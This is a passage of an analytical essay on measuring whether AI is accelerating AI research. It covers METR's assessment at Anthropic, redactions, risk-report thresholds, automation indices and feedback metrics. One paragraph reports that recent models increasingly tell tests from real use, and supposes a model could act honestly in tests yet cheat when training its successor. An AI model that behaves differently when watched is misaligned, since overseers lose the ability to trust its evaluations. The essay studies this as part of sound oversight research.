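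The size of the uplift could help distinguish the two views. For unlimited AI labour to multiply research labour by ten, AI would have to do at least 90 percent of the work if tasks come in fixed proportions, or 59 percent if σ is 0.61. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent in August is far below both. An uplift of 1.3, the figure Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey, would require AI to do only 23 percent of the work even with fixed proportions. If the sceptics are right about uplift, the recent acceleration is compatible with a hard limit. If Cotra is right, research tasks must be easier to substitute for one another than these models assume, or AI must be helping a great deal with tasks it cannot yet do alone. The second explanation is plausible because Claude rated itself as at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research.

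The next few generations of models should be more informative than the acceleration so far. If progress keeps speeding up while people still choose the problems and experiment compute stays on its old trend, it would be hard to argue that choosing problems was the missing ability. That argument would look much stronger if the pace levels off at two or three times the old rate.

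## What outsiders can verify about each threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI will see the next few generations of models before anyone else does. They will also know how many chips their researchers used and which decisions people still made. Everyone else has to rely on one of three levels of access:

- Public models and data: released models that anyone can test, open competitions, and published papers and code.
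- Figures that companies publish about themselves, such as the share of code AI writes, staff surveys and internal benchmark scores.
- Inspection inside a company, where outsiders see private data and interview staff on terms the company has accepted.

Some testing falls between these levels. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to test the model and could read its reasoning. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

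The table covers the five candidate abilities and the feedback condition, which in Burtsev's model means an R above one.

| | Public models and data | Company's own figures | Inspection inside the company | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether released models can complete set programming tasks | How much code AI writes | Whether engineers get more done with AI | How well unreleased models code, and what the extra code is worth |
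| Experimentation | Results on problems with a clear score | How many experiments agents run | Records of real projects, including failures | How much compute each success took |
| Reliability | Time horizons on checkable tasks | Success rates on employees' requests | How often people rescue long projects | Projects the company dropped without recording why |
| Taste | Choice of experiments on a fixed budget | Comparisons of AI's choices with researchers' choices | Who really sets research priorities | What the rejected projects would have found |
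| Self-verification | Whether gains hold up on tests the AI never saw | Results from models that AI helped train | Who or what approved each change to a successor | Errors that every check missed |
| Feedback above one | Whether released models improve faster | Trends in internal scores and automation | Estimates of each part of the feedback loop over several generations | What would have happened with chips and staff fixed |

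Anyone can repeat a public test, but such tests are becoming less informative. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, a better model can't score much higher. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a November note for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. This is a particular problem for self-verification, since a model that behaves honestly in a test might still cheat when it trains its successor.

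Company figures cover real work, but outsiders often know too little to interpret them. After Anthropic published a survey in which staff reported a median fourfold productivity gain, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long staff had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic for its own precise estimate of the speed-up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

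The most detailed inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed private data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

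Anthropic also shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's tests for the most advanced systems.

Most of the team agreed on the estimate of about twice the historical pace. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. Some news coverage omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

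METR disclosed two possible influences on its judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Both influences are hard to avoid when an inspector needs expert staff and the company's permission.

### How solid is the doubling?

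The public part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, such an index uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so an AI model can receive a score without taking every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few tests link the two sets.

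To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. METR put the break at October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

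The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because an index has no natural unit. The further apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty, the more a model has improved when it begins to solve them.

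When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, much of the apparent acceleration never happened.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may just have been late to get the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI. Each company's pace of progress on the public index has roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough.

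This fits the dates well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued. Either a better training method or growing help from AI could produce a lasting, steeper trend, so the slope alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Data from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. The public models alone could also be explained by a single large jump at Anthropic with Mythos, followed by a return to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer internal models rule out that explanation and raise the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points quite well, which would still mean a lasting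 speedup, but less than a doubling.

Public evidence can also lag behind internal models. At 29 points a year, a company that used a model for three months before releasing it would be about seven points ahead of what outsiders could test, which is almost half a year of progress at the earlier pace.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

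The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The 12-fold gain they reported in October came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR considered it very loose evidence.

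AI's share of the acceleration could be much smaller if extra experiment compute, which METR did not rule out, was also a cause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, and calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for extra chips.

A simple example shows why the reduction is so large. Suppose AI doubles effective research labour and the company also doubles experiment compute beyond its usual growth. Progress then becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the increase and compute 45 percent. If other causes such as hiring account for a fifth of the total acceleration, as METR guesses, AI labour accounts for four-fifths of 55 percent, or 44 percent.

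Figures on compute use would help a great deal here. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Even a completed check might not have shown how fast experiment compute was growing.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

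Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, since a precise account of what sped up Anthropic's research would be useful to its competitors, but it means that outsiders are likely to see the least of the most important evidence.

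The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Outsiders can redraw the published chart, as dprkay did, and argue about where the lines should go, but they cannot check the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for it were redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers also cannot see which obstacles METR considered or how it ruled them out.

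Publishing all the evidence might not end the dispute. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. But publication would let more people test those interpretations. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential congressional review would let some officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

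### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's risk reports have to address whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. METR noted in an updated review that the February 2026 report's conclusion on this question relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The report also did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

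The next report, in August, was 186 pages long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

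The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

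METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR was right to leave this open, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. By saying "not yet", Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it had itself.

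By November Anthropic expected that it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. They don't necessarily disagree much about the facts. Three choices could put the company on either side:

- The baseline. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, even a doubled pace might be unimpressive by another company's standards.
- The cause. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling. METR's 80 percent would easily satisfy this, while Tadepalli's figure of less than half might not.
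- The burden of proof. An estimate of about two, with anything from 1.3 to 3 possible, leaves the company close to an even chance of having crossed.

When a threshold is meant to trigger precautions, the burden of proof probably matters most. A company that acts only once it is confident that the ratio exceeds two could be well past the threshold by then.

### What Anthropic's automation index measures

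Claude led 26 percent of model-development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent or less early in the year, according to its own ratings on Anthropic's automation index. The index measures autonomy, so it is more relevant to replacement thresholds than to speed. It also covers actual work, including work that no benchmark resembles. Claude's self-grading is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase in about half a year, although a newer version of Claude might rate the same work differently from an older one.

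The mix of work is a harder problem, because AI's share can rise without people doing any less. In a hypothetical lab, people lead 99 units of work each month and AI leads one. The lab then gives its agents 34 more units that nobody would have done without AI, so AI now leads 35 of 134 units, or 26 percent. The extra work might be valuable, or it might consist mostly of what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", but an index that weighted every unit equally would give the same result either way.

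An inspector could reduce these doubts fairly easily by having people rate a random sample of work from February and August without knowing the date or the model. The raters could then estimate how much of the August work the company would have paid someone to do in February. If their ratings rose as sharply as Claude's, the index would be good evidence of growing autonomy, but it would not show whether the next model improved faster as a result.

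### The NanoGPT speedrun and rates of discovery

Public competitions such as the NanoGPT speedrun avoid many of these problems because anyone can see the task, the rules and the winning code. In an April 2026 note, METR classified the contributions that people and agents had made to the speedrun, and asked what such contests can reveal about the acceleration of AI research.

The speedrun is unusually similar to the AI research loop because a winning entry is a real improvement in how to train a language model. Outsiders can rerun each winning entry. A long series of records also gives some evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the same number of competitors cuts the time by smaller and smaller percentages, the returns to their effort have probably fallen.

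But the public record mostly contains successes. Outsiders can't tell a record set after three attempts from one set after agents made 3,000, unless the record-setter publishes the failures and the amount of compute used. It is also hard to separate human and AI contributions when a person has the idea and an agent makes it work. And results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so agents could dominate the speedrun while contributing little to a frontier training run.

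In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records cover work by thousands of people at many organisations, so no single company can choose what outsiders see.

Only large changes should be easy to detect this way. If a field normally reports 20 discoveries a month, with random variation, a rise to 24 in a single month is well within the usual fluctuation. A lasting 20 percent increase would take about a year of data to stand out at around two standard errors, while a doubling would usually be visible within a month or two.

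Knowing what caused an increase is harder. The number of reported security flaws can rise because AI finds more, more people are looking, or people publish flaws they once kept private. Discoveries can also vary enormously in importance. Of the three fields, algorithms are the most relevant to AI self-improvement, since a better algorithm could make the next model cheaper to train. A surge in mathematical results shows that AI is useful for research, but most theorems don't improve AI.

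### Metrics that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics that would give outsiders a fuller picture, and sorts them by who could collect them. The paper argues that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Outside researchers could start by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. They could also design staff surveys and build software that records how researchers divide their time. Companies could fairly easily track headcount, compute and the capital share of research spending, but randomised comparisons of people with and without AI would take much more effort. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

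Most of these metrics bear on replacement. If researchers spend less time on experiments, and the capital share of the company's research spending (the part that goes to chips instead of salaries) grows, AI has probably taken over some of their work. The capital share also helps test claims about feedback. For example, the result of Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation depends on how much research money still goes to people. But the share could rise simply because chips had become more expensive, so headcount and compute figures are helpful as well.

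Industry totals protect trade secrets but hide differences between companies. If one lab automated nearly all its research while four others changed little, the average might look unremarkable. The public would miss the change, though a regulator with the separate figures would notice it.

Some of the proposed metrics concern oversight. Companies could count the high-stakes decisions they delegate to AI and look back at the errors that human reviewers missed. If both rose together, that would be worrying even if research were not speeding up. Outsiders could therefore learn something important about safety from these metrics without determining whether progress is self-sustaining.

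### Why speed is easier to check than feedback

To check a speed threshold, an inspector needs a measure of capability, a baseline and enough models to fit a trend. METR's assessment shows how uncertain that trend can be, but each new model adds a data point. Checking the feedback condition requires several quantities that no one has measured, and Burtsev argues that they have to be estimated over successive development cycles.

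His quantities suggest what an inspector would have to do:

- Recursive gain: randomly give some research teams the new model and others the previous one, with the same chips, and compare what they discover. METR's pilot study with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did this for one task.
- Operational closure: follow a sample of improvements proposed by AI and find out how much of their potential benefit reaches the next model.
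- Length of the development cycle: record how long it takes before an improvement in one model helps researchers build another. METR had a useful starting point in the dates on which Anthropic gave most employees access to each model.
- Hardness of the frontier: estimate how much less a team with the same tools and chips would discover now than one model generation ago.
- Transfer between organisations: trace how much one lab's improvements help the others.

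An inspector would also have to measure capability, which Burtsev defines by the cost of research tasks. Outsiders can estimate this cost for released models from the prices companies charge, though these may differ from the cost of running the models. For unreleased models, they would need the company's accounts.

Hardness may be the most difficult to measure. No company keeps a research team on old tools to measure how quickly its discoveries slow down. An inspector could ask a few teams to use an older model for a month, but researchers who had seen the newer model's results would still know them. A public contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun might provide a rough substitute, if competitors recorded their failed attempts and compute use.

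Errors in these quantities also multiply. In the earlier example, R was 1.25. If the estimates of gain, closure and hardness could each be wrong by a fifth in either direction, R could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.25. Even an inspector with surprisingly good data would not know whether the feedback was fading or growing.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes three links in the economist's version of the problem: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. With compute fixed, self-sustaining progress depends on the combined strength of all three.

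METR's assessment made Davidson think the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He also became somewhat more confident in the second, because progress had roughly doubled without a shortage of experiment compute stopping it. He raised his estimate of the third only a little. He thinks anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise that estimate more, since something must have made research more productive.

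This last argument is helpful but incomplete. If Tadepalli is right and Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute, then the extra compute raised total effort, and neither the first nor the third link has to be much stronger than people thought. The evidence for the second link would also weaken, because labour would have had more chips than usual when it produced the doubling. Davidson himself thinks a compute bottleneck could still appear later and that the question of an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

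A company could make the question easier to answer by keeping experiment compute on its old trend for a few model generations and publishing the results, but it would have little commercial reason to do so. Labs also learn from one another, so confirming feedback above one for the whole industry would require access to several competing companies at once.
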